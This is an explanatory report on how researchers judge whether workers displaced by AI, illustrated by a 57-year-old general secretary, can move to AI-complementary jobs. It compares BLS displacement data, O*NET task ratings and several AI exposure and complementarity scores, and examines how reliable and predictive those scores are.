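# Measuring whether displaced workers can move to AI-complementary jobs

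## What has to be known to say that a worker is stranded

AI may shrink some office and professional jobs because software can now do much of the work. It may make others more valuable by raising what the people in them can produce. Economists call the second kind AI-complementary jobs, though studies differ on how to identify them. The hope is that people who lose the first kind of job will move into the second.

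To judge which displaced workers could move to AI-complementary jobs, researchers combine three kinds of data: scores of AI exposure (how far AI can do or speed up an occupation's tasks), measures of how similar two occupations are, and records of who has moved from one occupation to another. None of these directly measures whether a worker is stranded, which depends on her old job, the other jobs around her and her own circumstances.

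### Displaced workers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people as displaced if they are 20 or over, worked for a wage or salary, and lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. According to BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million Americans were displaced from 2023 through 2025, 3.3 million of them after at least three years with the employer. Of those 3.3 million, 66.1% were employed again in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

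The interviewers do not ask whether a machine took over the work. A secretary whose employer buys scheduling software and eliminates her job is recorded as "position abolished", and so is one whose department merged with another. That category is the largest, with 44.4% of long-tenured displaced workers. An occupation can also shrink a good deal while displacing few people, if employers don't replace those who retire. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports, from the US government's monthly household survey, that the number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024. Presumably many of those jobs disappeared when someone left and was not replaced.

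The fall may also have been smaller than it looks. *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, an entry in the BLS careers handbook, puts the number of secretarial jobs in 2024 at 3.5 million, not 2.1 million. That total combines four detailed occupations, the largest of which has 1.9 million jobs. The two counts evidently define the occupation differently, so part of the decline may be a change in whom statisticians classify as a secretary.

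### Occupations and tasks

An occupation is a category that statisticians create to group jobs with similar duties. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification, which gives each detailed occupation a six-digit code. General secretaries are 43-6014, legal secretaries 43-6012 and medical secretaries 43-6013. A legal secretary who becomes a medical secretary has changed occupation under the six-digit codes, but not if the analyst treats all secretaries as one group. Any figure for how often people switch occupations therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides them.

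A task is one activity within a job, such as scheduling appointments. Most research on AI and jobs takes its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation.

O*NET's ratings come from people who hold the jobs and from experts on them. The database covers 912 occupations, and the August 2026 release updated 208 of them (O*NET Resource Center, *What's New?*, 2026), so most of the ratings are older than the latest version number suggests. Few other countries have anything as detailed, so researchers elsewhere often match the American profiles to local occupations, which is risky where the same job title covers different work.

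O*NET OnLine's entry for general secretaries, *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, lists 31 tasks with an importance rating for each. Answering telephones and greeting visitors have the highest rating, 83. Entering information into databases is rated 81, scheduling appointments 73, composing routine correspondence and reports 71, and ordering supplies 58. Hardly any secretary does all 31 tasks, since the profile is an average over schools, law firms and town halls. The survey answers also reflect how people see their own work. For example, 62% of respondents called the job "not at all automated", while 93% use e-mail every day.

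### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of such tasks and ask whether a person or a machine will do each one. According to *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using a machine for each task, and picks the cheaper. The firm cannot replace one task with another, because the product needs all of them. Welding a car's chassis, for example, does not make up for leaving out the brakes. As AI gets better or cheaper, firms use machines for more of the tasks.

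The median wage of a general secretary in 2024 was $22.26 an hour. In a hypothetical case, a secretary earning that wage takes 45 minutes to write up the minutes of a meeting, which costs the employer about $16.70. If software drafts them for a dollar and she spends ten minutes checking the draft, the cost falls to about $4.70. The writing therefore moves to the software, while she does the checking, which may be a new task.

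The effect on her job is less obvious. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, distinguish three effects. The displacement effect is the direct loss of work when AI does what people did. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because cheaper output may sell in larger quantities and require more labour in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage. The balance depends heavily on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Offices won't want many more meeting minutes just because they are cheaper, so an office might keep two secretaries where it had three, and it might also hand the remaining tasks to managers. BLS's handbook describes both changes, with staff now preparing their own documents and executive secretaries each supporting several managers.

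The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues draws on a distinction from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If AI takes over the tasks in a job that need little expertise, the remaining work is more expert, so pay tends to rise and fewer people qualify, whereas if AI takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. The AI-complementary jobs with rising pay would therefore often be the ones that are getting harder for displaced workers to enter.

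The basic versions of the theory assume that displaced workers move at once to other work, perhaps at lower pay, and that everyone who wants a job has one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list this among the framework's limits. No worker can be stranded under these assumptions, so identifying stranded workers requires a model that allows for unemployment and delays in moving between jobs.

### One secretary, six questions

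A displaced worker is stranded if she cannot move, within a stated time, to a job with comparable pay in an occupation that is not itself shrinking. This is a working definition that no statistical agency uses. It would apply, for example, to a 57-year-old general secretary in a small city who was paid the 2024 median of $46,290 until her employer abolished her post, if she could not find such a job in that time. Other studies use "trapped" or "vulnerable" to mean different things. Manning and Aguirre call an occupation "vulnerable" if it has high AI exposure and its workers have little capacity to adapt, and they say that predicting displacement is outside the scope of their paper. A count of people in vulnerable occupations therefore shows how many would be badly placed if they lost their jobs.

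The tool for predicting whether a job will disappear is an exposure score, built by rating an occupation's tasks against what AI can do, but it is a weak one. Manning and Aguirre call exposure at best an often necessary, but never sufficient, condition for displacement by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, BLS warns that the categories are not an estimate of worker replacement and that the underlying scores treat tasks as independent of one another. A secretary's tasks are not independent. If AI can do two thirds of the work but the remaining third needs someone at the front desk all day, the job may survive. The trade outlet TechInformed notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both in BLS's top exposure category, yet BLS projects that by 2035 employment will shrink by 5% for customer service representatives and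 grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

**Which other jobs could she do?** Similarity measures compare occupations' task or skill profiles, and mobility records show where earlier secretaries went. The BLS handbook has a simpler list of ten occupations with similar duties, which is enough for an example. The pay column compares each job's 2024 median pay with hers.

| Similar occupation | Usual entry requirement | Median pay against hers |
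|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | Postsecondary award | +45% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Associate's degree | +32% |
| Medical records specialists | Postsecondary award | +9% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Some college | +6% |
| Financial clerks | High school diploma | +5% |
| Travel agents | High school diploma | +5% |
| Information clerks | Varies | −6% |
| General office clerks | High school diploma | −6% |
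| Medical transcriptionists | Postsecondary award | −19% |
| Receptionists | High school diploma | −20% |

**Are those jobs open, and near her?** Vacancy data and projections help answer this. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows office and administrative support occupations losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major group. Because people retire or move on, BLS still expects about 1.7 million openings a year in these occupations even as they shrink.

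On location, a review from Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes it as somewhat reassuring that clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular local markets. Manning and Aguirre find that the occupations they call vulnerable make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals of the Mountain West and Midwest. These findings can both be right, since clerical jobs exist everywhere, but a small state capital may have a great many of them and few other jobs to apply for.

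**Do the jobs pay as much?** Six of the ten jobs in the table above do, and the two that pay far more require a credential she may not have. It is harder to decide how large a pay cut still counts as comparable pay. According to BLS displacement figures, among long-tenured workers who lost full-time jobs, were back in full-time work in January 2026 and reported their old pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before. If a cut of up to 20% also counts as comparable, the share rises to about 73%.

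**Will AI shrink those jobs too?** Exposure scores are needed again here, this time for the destination jobs. The jobs nearest to hers are near because they consist of the same tasks, so software that drafts letters and keeps calendars works equally well in them. BLS projects that employment will fall by 26% for data entry keyers and 34% for word processors and typists by 2035. These projections cannot settle the question, though. They assume that technology will advance much as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year, so they could not show a surplus of clerical workers. BLS says its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technological change sped up sharply.

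Her best option may have little to do with AI. BLS projected that the number of medical secretaries would grow by 4% from 2024 to 2034 because healthcare is growing, and their median pay was within 4% of hers. A worker can therefore avoid being stranded without moving to an AI-complementary job.

**How long does the move take?** Only histories of displaced people can answer this, and the BLS survey does so roughly. It interviewed people once, in January 2026, about jobs lost at any time in the previous three years, so it groups people out of work for a month with people out for thirty. Among long-tenured displaced workers, those from office and administrative jobs had an unemployment rate of 29.5% at the time of the survey, compared with 18.3% for the whole group. Their re-employment rate, 63.9%, was still close to the average because few of them had given up looking. The survey's national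 sample is 60,000 households, so the percentages for office and administrative workers probably rest on a couple of hundred people at most.

Age matters, since only 57.3% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found work, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54. According to the Daily Herald, 34% of secretaries are 55 or older, compared with 23% of the whole workforce. Savings also matter. Manning and Aguirre review research showing that people with savings can search for longer instead of taking the first offer, though the evidence that they end up better paid is weak.

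### Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to move

Of the three tools, only the mobility records show what people did. But they mostly record people who left a job by choice, and more data would not fix that. Revised figures from BLS (2026) show that Americans quit 3.2 million jobs in December 2025, while employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people. Unlike the 57-year-old secretary, someone who quits has usually chosen when to leave and often has another job lined up.

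Past moves make some routes look easier than they are, since a secretary who became an executive assistant at $74,260 may have been promoted with a boss to vouch for her. They can also make an open route look closed. If few secretaries have gone to work for the Postal Service, where median pay was $59,880 in 2025 and no formal credential is required, that may be because few wanted to.

The records of job moves also come mostly from ordinary times. When one secretary leaves an office, she can compete on normal terms for a financial clerk's job across town. If AI cuts clerical work broadly, secretaries, data entry keyers and customer service staff will all apply for that job in the same month. The displacement survey covers people who were forced out of their jobs, but its sample is far too small to show where the secretaries among them went.

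## How AI exposure and complementarity are scored

Researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking the occupation into tasks or abilities, rating each one, and averaging the ratings. Some base their ratings on task descriptions, some compare AI's applications with human abilities, and AI companies look at what people ask their chatbots to do. Measures of complementarity came later, and most combine an exposure score with other information.

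### Rating tasks on paper

Most later work builds on scores from 2023, by a team mainly from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could let a worker of average skill finish a task in half the time or less at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

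- E0: a model can't halve the time, or the task needs a great deal of contact between people.
- E1: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone can't, but software built around the model could.

A task counts as exposed if a model can cut the time it takes by at least 50%. If a model cuts the time needed to write up a meeting from 45 minutes to 10, the task counts as exposed. If it cuts the time only to 25 minutes, the task is scored E0 (not exposed), even though the model saves 20 minutes each time. The researchers call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

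Their main score, β, is the share of an occupation's tasks labeled E1 plus half the share labeled E2. E2 tasks count half because somebody still has to build and install the software. Tasks that O*NET classifies as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. The table applies this to five of a general secretary's tasks. The labels are illustrative readings of the rubric, and the example assumes that only ordering supplies is supplemental.

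| Task | Label | Reason | Weight | Weight × label value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compose routine letters | E1 | Writing to instructions | 2 | 2 |
| Schedule appointments | E2 | The rubric gives restaurant bookings E2 | 2 | 1 |
| Enter information into databases | E2 | Needs a link to the database | 2 | 1 |
| Order supplies | E2 | Needs a link to the ordering system | 1 | 0.5 |
| Greet visitors | E0 | In person | 2 | 0 |
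| Total | | | 9 | 4.5 |

Her β is 4.5 ÷ 9, or 0.50. With E1 tasks alone the score would be 0.22, and with E2 tasks at full value it would be 0.78, so the score depends heavily on how much software one expects employers to install. A rater might also reasonably label database entry E1, since a chatbot can turn a pasted document into rows ready to load, and that one change would raise β to 0.61. Such disagreements were common. GPT-4, which rated all the tasks, chose the same label as the human raters about 66% of the time.

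The human raters were the researchers and people who already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so most of them had not done the jobs in question. They mostly rated general activities without seeing the associated occupations. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier, who hands over money in person, and an online merchant. The labels measure time saved, regardless of who does the work. In the rubric's examples, prescribing allergy medicine is an E2 task, even though a doctor must still make the decision.

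These scores describe the language models of early 2023, which accepted inputs of about 2,000 words and lacked facts from the previous year. Looking up current information on the internet was scored E2, but ordinary chatbots now do it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy analysts still use these old scores while newer measures stay within the research community.

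There are several newer measures. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) asks whether a model could learn a task by reinforcement learning (practising and receiving rewards for success), rather than whether AI could halve the time the task takes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rates the tasks, which must also pass a test of physical feasibility. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) offers an open index that other researchers can re-estimate. It also considers the conditions of the work, because a task that looks suitable for AI on paper may need physical access, an exact result or someone who answers for the consequences.

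### Comparing AI with human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted a method they had published in 2021, which does without tasks. O*NET also describes each occupation as a mix of 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. The three researchers took ten AI applications, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and asked a crowd of online raters how closely each one related to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, got 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The ten numbers add up to the ability's exposure, A. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in the job:

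AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I)

Suppose there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. A job in which oral comprehension has 80% of the weight would score 5.2, and one in which it has 20% would score 2.8.

For the 2023 version, Felten and colleagues set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. The scores hardly changed (their correlation with the old scores is 0.979), though telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors as the most exposed occupation. The researchers left open whether a model would give telemarketers prompts suited to each customer or bots would make the calls.

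The raters judged how related an application is to an ability. The scores don't measure how well AI performs, so they would stay the same even if a model became twice as good. For its employment projections, BLS first used the 2021 scores to find the occupations AI was most likely to affect, and later switched to the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

### Counting what people use AI for

AI companies have records of what people do with their models, which outside raters lack. Working for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a score from such records in 2026. In one of their examples, the 2023 raters had considered authorising drug refills fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a model could speed up this task, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

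Their method, which they call observed exposure, starts from work-related conversations that they match to O*NET tasks. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, spell out the arithmetic. A task scores zero if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, about 100 queries, or if its 2023 value is below 0.5. Any other task scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (share of its use that is automated)

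Use is automated when a person or a company's software hands the whole task to Claude, and augmentative when a person works through the task with Claude. Automated use counts fully and augmentative use counts half. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. For example, if 60% of Claude's letter-writing is automated, the task scores 0.8 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If secretaries spend 20% of their time on letters, the task adds 0.16 to the occupation's score.

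Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage by Claude, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero coverage. In computing and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings suggest that models could speed up 94% of the work, while Claude's observed coverage is 33%.

The measure is meant to follow actual use, but about 44% of tasks score zero however often people now use Claude for them, because they fail the 2023 test. Anthropic lists updating the test's early 2023 ratings among the improvements to make. The records also show the task but not who asked, so a shop owner who has Claude draft a contract presumably raises the score for lawyers.

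In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 instead of using the 2023 ratings. They used a language model to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities" twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. For example, when someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems and the AI's is advising others on technology.

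An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution to an occupation's score is then

completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope × importance to the occupation

Scope means how much of the activity the AI could handle. If Copilot completes 80% of requests for an activity, shows at least moderate scope in half of them, and the activity carries 20% of the weight in a job, that activity adds 0.08 to the job's score. Adding up the activities and averaging the user and AI versions of the score gives 0.33 for information and record clerks, 0.24 for secretaries and administrative assistants, 0.17 for lawyers and judges, and 0.04 for home health aides and nursing assistants. The scores are mainly useful for comparing occupations, because a different cut-off would change every number. The researchers chose 0.05% so that as few occupations as possible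 would have all or none of their activities covered.

The matching is also uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately about which activities a conversation involved. The technology has changed a lot since 2024, but Counts and several of the same researchers have since applied the method to workplace Copilot use in early 2026.

Tomlinson and colleagues say it would be a mistake to assume that AI will replace occupations that score high on the AI side and help those that score high on the user side. They point to cash machines, which took over a central task of bank tellers but also made each branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

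BLS's AI exposure categories now draw on both theoretical ratings and records of actual use, including the Copilot scores. According to TechInformed, the categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation.

### The IMF's index: judges and clerks

In 2023 the International Monetary Fund published an index that tries to make that distinction for whole occupations. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, argued that whether AI replaces or supports people depends less on their tasks than on the setting. Would a society let AI make this decision unsupervised? Who would be responsible if it went wrong? They looked for answers in O*NET's "work contexts", survey items about working conditions, and chose 11 of the 57. To these they added O*NET's "job zone", a rating from 1 to 5 of how much preparation a job needs. They grouped the twelve items into six components:

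- Communication: face-to-face discussion and public speaking.
- Responsibility: for outcomes and for other people's health.
- Physical conditions: outdoor work and physical closeness to others.
- Criticality: the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions.
- Routine: how far the job is from being automated already, and how unstructured it is.
- Skills: the job zone.

Each component gets a score out of 100. The average of the six, divided by 100, is the occupation's potential complementarity, θ. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The researchers then shrink the Felten exposure score accordingly:

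adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

If two occupations both have an exposure of 1, one with a θ of 0.70 has an adjusted exposure of 0.61, while one with a θ of 0.45 has an adjusted exposure of 0.86. A higher adjusted exposure is supposed to mean a greater risk of replacement.

Pizzinelli and colleagues also split occupations at the median of each measure, which gives four groups. Judges and clerks are both in the high-exposure half because their jobs consist largely of reading, writing and handling information. Judges are in the high-complementarity half because they speak in public, have wide freedom to decide, can do great harm with a wrong decision, and need long training. Clerks are in the low-complementarity half because they typically follow set procedures, have less responsibility and need less preparation. Telemarketers are also in the low-complementarity half, though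 their exposure is about the same as lawyers'.

The index depends on its authors' judgement of which conditions matter, as they acknowledge, and on the choice to weight all six components equally. The 62% of general secretaries who told O*NET that their job is "not at all automated" raise their occupation's θ, although a job that has not been automated yet may be next. Outdoor work also raises θ, whether or not AI helps with it. Because the index is cut at the median, occupations scoring 0.57 and 0.59 fall into opposite categories.

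Pizzinelli and colleagues expected complementarity to protect workers less as AI became more precise and people trusted it more. If so, θ will be least reliable where AI improves fastest. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) makes the distinction task by task instead. It used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 countries for exposure, and then to rate the exposed tasks for the effect on labour, with a separate label for tasks where the only effect is substitution.

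### OpenAI's framework: is a person needed, and will customers buy more?

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026) starts with exposure and adds two things to it.

One factor is human necessity, which is whether an occupation needs a person for legal or accountability reasons, for the relationship itself (as in teaching), or for physical work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model sorted occupations on this basis. Court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript. The framework doesn't count weaker preferences for a person, so customer service representatives get no credit for the many callers who would still rather speak to a human.

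The other factor is demand. A GPT-5.4 model estimated how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit of output by 10% and the price falls by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 0.8, the estimate for home health aides, customers buy 8% more and employment falls by about 3% (0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97). With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 15% more and employment rises by 3.5%. In this simplified case, employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.1.

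Combining the three measures gives four groups of American jobs. About 18% are at higher risk of automation because they are exposed, don't strictly need a person, and face too little extra demand. Another 24% will reorganise and still need people, but perhaps fewer of them. About 12% could grow with AI because demand responds strongly enough, and 46% should see less change in the near term. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* later applied the method to Europe.

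Of the measures described here, this one comes closest to estimating how the number of jobs would change. But both of its new inputs came from a language model, and Richmond calls the elasticities approximations that cannot replace causal evidence. The older input, theoretical exposure, still comes from the 2023 ratings.

### What "AI-complementary" can mean

Economists have a technical test for complements, and Steele and Cruz illustrate it with an analyst who writes reports using software. Output is

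Y = [0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is the software input, H is the analyst's hours, and ρ sets how easily one can stand in for the other. With 10 units of each, the firm gets ten reports. Now let the software become twice as efficient. If the firm still wants only ten reports, it needs about 6.7 hours from the analyst when the two are strong complements (ρ = −1), and about 1.8 hours when they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8). Even a worker who complements the software loses hours unless somebody wants more reports.

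None of the scores above estimates ρ for an occupation. Researchers use proxies instead, and "AI-complementary" can mean at least three things: that law, custom or context protects the job from replacement, that people in it use AI as an assistant, or that its pay or employment grows as AI spreads. An occupation can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

| Occupation | Shielded? | Assisted? | Growing? |
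|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Court reporters | Yes, where a human must certify | Unclear | Unclear |
| Customer service representatives | No | Yes | No |
| Software developers | No | Yes | Probably |
| Data scientists | No | Yes | Yes |

Judges, lawyers and court reporters are complementary in the shielded sense, which means their work still requires a person but not necessarily as many people. As Richmond points out, accountability may keep lawyers necessary while each one handles far more work, so employment can fall if lower fees bring in few new clients. Court reporters depend on the rule about certificates, which legislators could change.

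Customer service representatives are complementary to AI in the assisted sense, at least in one experiment. Steele and Cruz describe a study of 5,000 call-centre workers in which AI-written scripts raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%, and by more for the less skilled. Yet the occupation ranks second highest on Anthropic's score, which gives automated use double weight, and BLS expects it to shrink. The evidence on computing jobs is also mixed. In the Copilot data they lean towards people using AI to improve their existing work, while in the Claude data programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation. The difference may arise partly because Claude's users lean towards coding and partly because the Copilot conversations are from 2024. Steele and Cruz also report that, among jobs that make heavy use of Claude, those that use it more as a complement pay modestly more,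 though this doesn't show that AI raised their pay.

If "AI-complementary" means growing, data scientists are the clearest case. BLS projects 35% more data scientist jobs by 2035, which TechInformed attributes partly to demand for AI systems. Software developers and graphic designers also qualify if OpenAI's estimates are right, because demand for their work is among the most responsive to price. Designers are a doubtful case, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report in their review that Chinese employers have been asking for design skills less often, and count these among the skills AI easily replaces.

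A displaced worker needs a job that is growing, or at least not shrinking. The measures most often labeled AI complementarity, such as the IMF's index, instead capture how well a job is shielded from AI, and the things that shield a job tend to keep newcomers out. Long training directly raises θ, the IMF's complementarity score, so a high score partly reflects how hard the occupation is to enter. For example, court reporting is the best paid of the jobs similar to a secretary's and has the clearest legal protection among them, but it requires a postsecondary award.

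## Do exposure scores agree, and do they predict?

A displaced secretary might compare the exposure scores of her old job and paralegal work to see whether paralegal work is safer. The scores help her only if they are reliable, meaning that repeating the rating gives much the same result. Scores built in different ways should also rank the two jobs in the same order. Most importantly, people in high-scoring occupations should later lose work or pay more often than people in low-scoring ones. Researchers have tested each of these properties, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

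### The same tasks, rated by different models

GPT-4 produced the 2023 scores by applying a rubric to each task. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the same rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, published by Yin's university, Northwestern, reports that the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Accountants were highly exposed in Claude's ratings but much less so in Gemini's.

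Yin's opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), instead describes the 14% to 51% range as a share of occupations. The 3.6-fold gap in the working paper is in mean exposure, so the university's account is probably right. The article also says that exposure predicted job losses under one model's ratings and job gains under another's. The working paper made this comparison across counties, and the gain was not statistically significant. Changing the rater therefore changes whether a job loss is detectable, which is still a problem.

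Lund and colleagues report that the disagreement is widest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, while ratings of purely physical and purely linguistic work are stable. A general secretary who writes letters and runs the front desk is closer to the hard-to-rate jobs than a translator is.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found steadier rankings of jobs, but not steadier scores. They had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 broad British occupation groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each activity was in their own job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Yet the rank correlation between any two models, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, was between 0.74 and 0.92. Repeating the rating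 with the same model hardly changed the order. Switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to a different company's model.

This is hard to reconcile with Yin's remark, in the Northwestern account, that the models' rankings barely correlate. Differences in design may explain much of the gap. The 2023 rubric requires one label per task, whereas Henseke and colleagues let a model split its answer between labels, for example 60% "a chatbot alone is enough" and 40% "needs extra software". They also rated activities within broad occupation groups, and any model can detect differences as large as those between office work and bricklaying.

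Much of the agreement may come from that easy distinction. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores whether a model could learn a task by practice. Its scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 scores across all occupations, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that pass its test of physical feasibility. Some of that fall is expected, because the two sets of scores measure different things and correlations usually shrink over a narrower range of jobs. But the secretary is choosing among desk jobs, so the lower figure is more relevant to her.

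Averaging over several models helps up to a point. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + this rater's own bias + noise

Averaging shrinks the last two terms, and in their data it raised reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96 for the panel of nine. It does not reduce the shared error. If all nine models overrate what a chatbot can do for a receptionist, the average will also be too high, even when reliability is high. Yin and colleagues object to using language models as raters at all for a similar reason, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. The objection is strong but not decisive, since Henseke and colleagues also checked their index against workers' reports of their own AI use and found that it added information to existing measures.

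Some of the disagreement would remain even if every rater were perfect. The 2023 rubric gives half credit to tasks that a model could speed up only with additional software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* had seven openly available models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks, and most of their difference from the 2023 labels was in this category. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. Under the 2023 labels, a chatbot alone can speed up one task and added software could speed up six more. Under the new labels, those counts are three and one. With half credit for the tasks that need added software, the occupation's exposure score is 0.40 under the 2023 labels and 0.35 under the new ones.

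| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Full | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The new labels make the occupation look more exposed if future software gets no credit, but less exposed if it gets half credit. The real index shows the same pattern, with more exposed workers than under the 2023 scores when only direct exposure counts and fewer at the usual half credit. The researchers argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the choice is about how much unbuilt software to treat as if it existed.

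Scores built from chatbot records avoid the rating problem but depend on who uses the chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, repeated one employment analysis, changing only the platform that supplied the usage data. The estimated change in employment after ChatGPT's release varied by a factor of 1.9. Data from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave estimates with opposite signs.

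### What the scores have in common

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared thirteen existing measures of how technology affects occupations. On average, one measure explained only 11% of the variation in another. The closest pair, at 49%, were Michael Webb's AI and software scores, both built by comparing the text of patents with task descriptions. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, occupations that score high on Webb's software measure tend to score low on an older measure of computer use.

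Much of this disagreement reflects differences in what the scores measure, not error. The thirteen include the share of workers with a bachelor's degree, a measure of routine manual work and a score for robots, which we shouldn't expect to agree with a score for chatbots. Eloundou and colleagues had already found that, with other measures held constant, their 2023 scores were negatively related to Webb's robot score and to the automation probabilities that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published in the 2010s. Robots and language models do different work, so a warehouse packer and a copywriter can rank in opposite orders on the two without either score being wrong.

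Scores for the same technology should agree, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's patent score and the scores of Felten and colleagues, which both measure exposure to AI and predate ChatGPT. More recent scores agree more closely. Schaal's own index, which rates tasks on factors such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten know-how the task needs, correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 scores, and the scores from Microsoft's Copilot records correlate with them at more than 0.7. However, Schaal's ratings also came from language models reading O*NET tasks, so a shared bias could explain some of the match.

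Even scores that agree may measure something besides AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly those that people can do from home, because both kinds of work rely heavily on computers. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between the 2023 AI scores and the share of job adverts offering remote work is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. The pandemic made remote work common shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so a study that looks only at AI exposure may attribute effects of remote work to AI.

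Lambert and Schindler studied the share of new hires who were junior, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure had a junior share 1.34 percentage points lower after 2022, compared with its own past and with less exposed occupations. When they accounted for remote work too, the figure for AI fell to 0.41, while the figure for remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. They propose that supervising and training beginners is harder from a distance, so firms with remote staff prefer experienced people.

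Lambert and Schindler's comparison may be unfair to AI exposure, because they measured remote work from what employers offered in job adverts but AI exposure from a language model's ratings, and the noisier measure tends to look weaker. They ran simulations and found that only an implausibly large error in the AI scores could have produced their result. But the simulations assumed random errors, and Yin and colleagues argue that AI raters' errors are not random. The result is still a good reason to distrust any study of exposure that leaves out remote work.

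Henseke and colleagues found the same problem in British data. Online job adverts fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of the nine raters' scores they used. When they controlled for remote work, seven of the nine estimates turned positive, two stayed slightly negative, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed by about 2% whichever model did the rating, though it had begun to narrow before ChatGPT.

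### Predicting unemployment before ChatGPT

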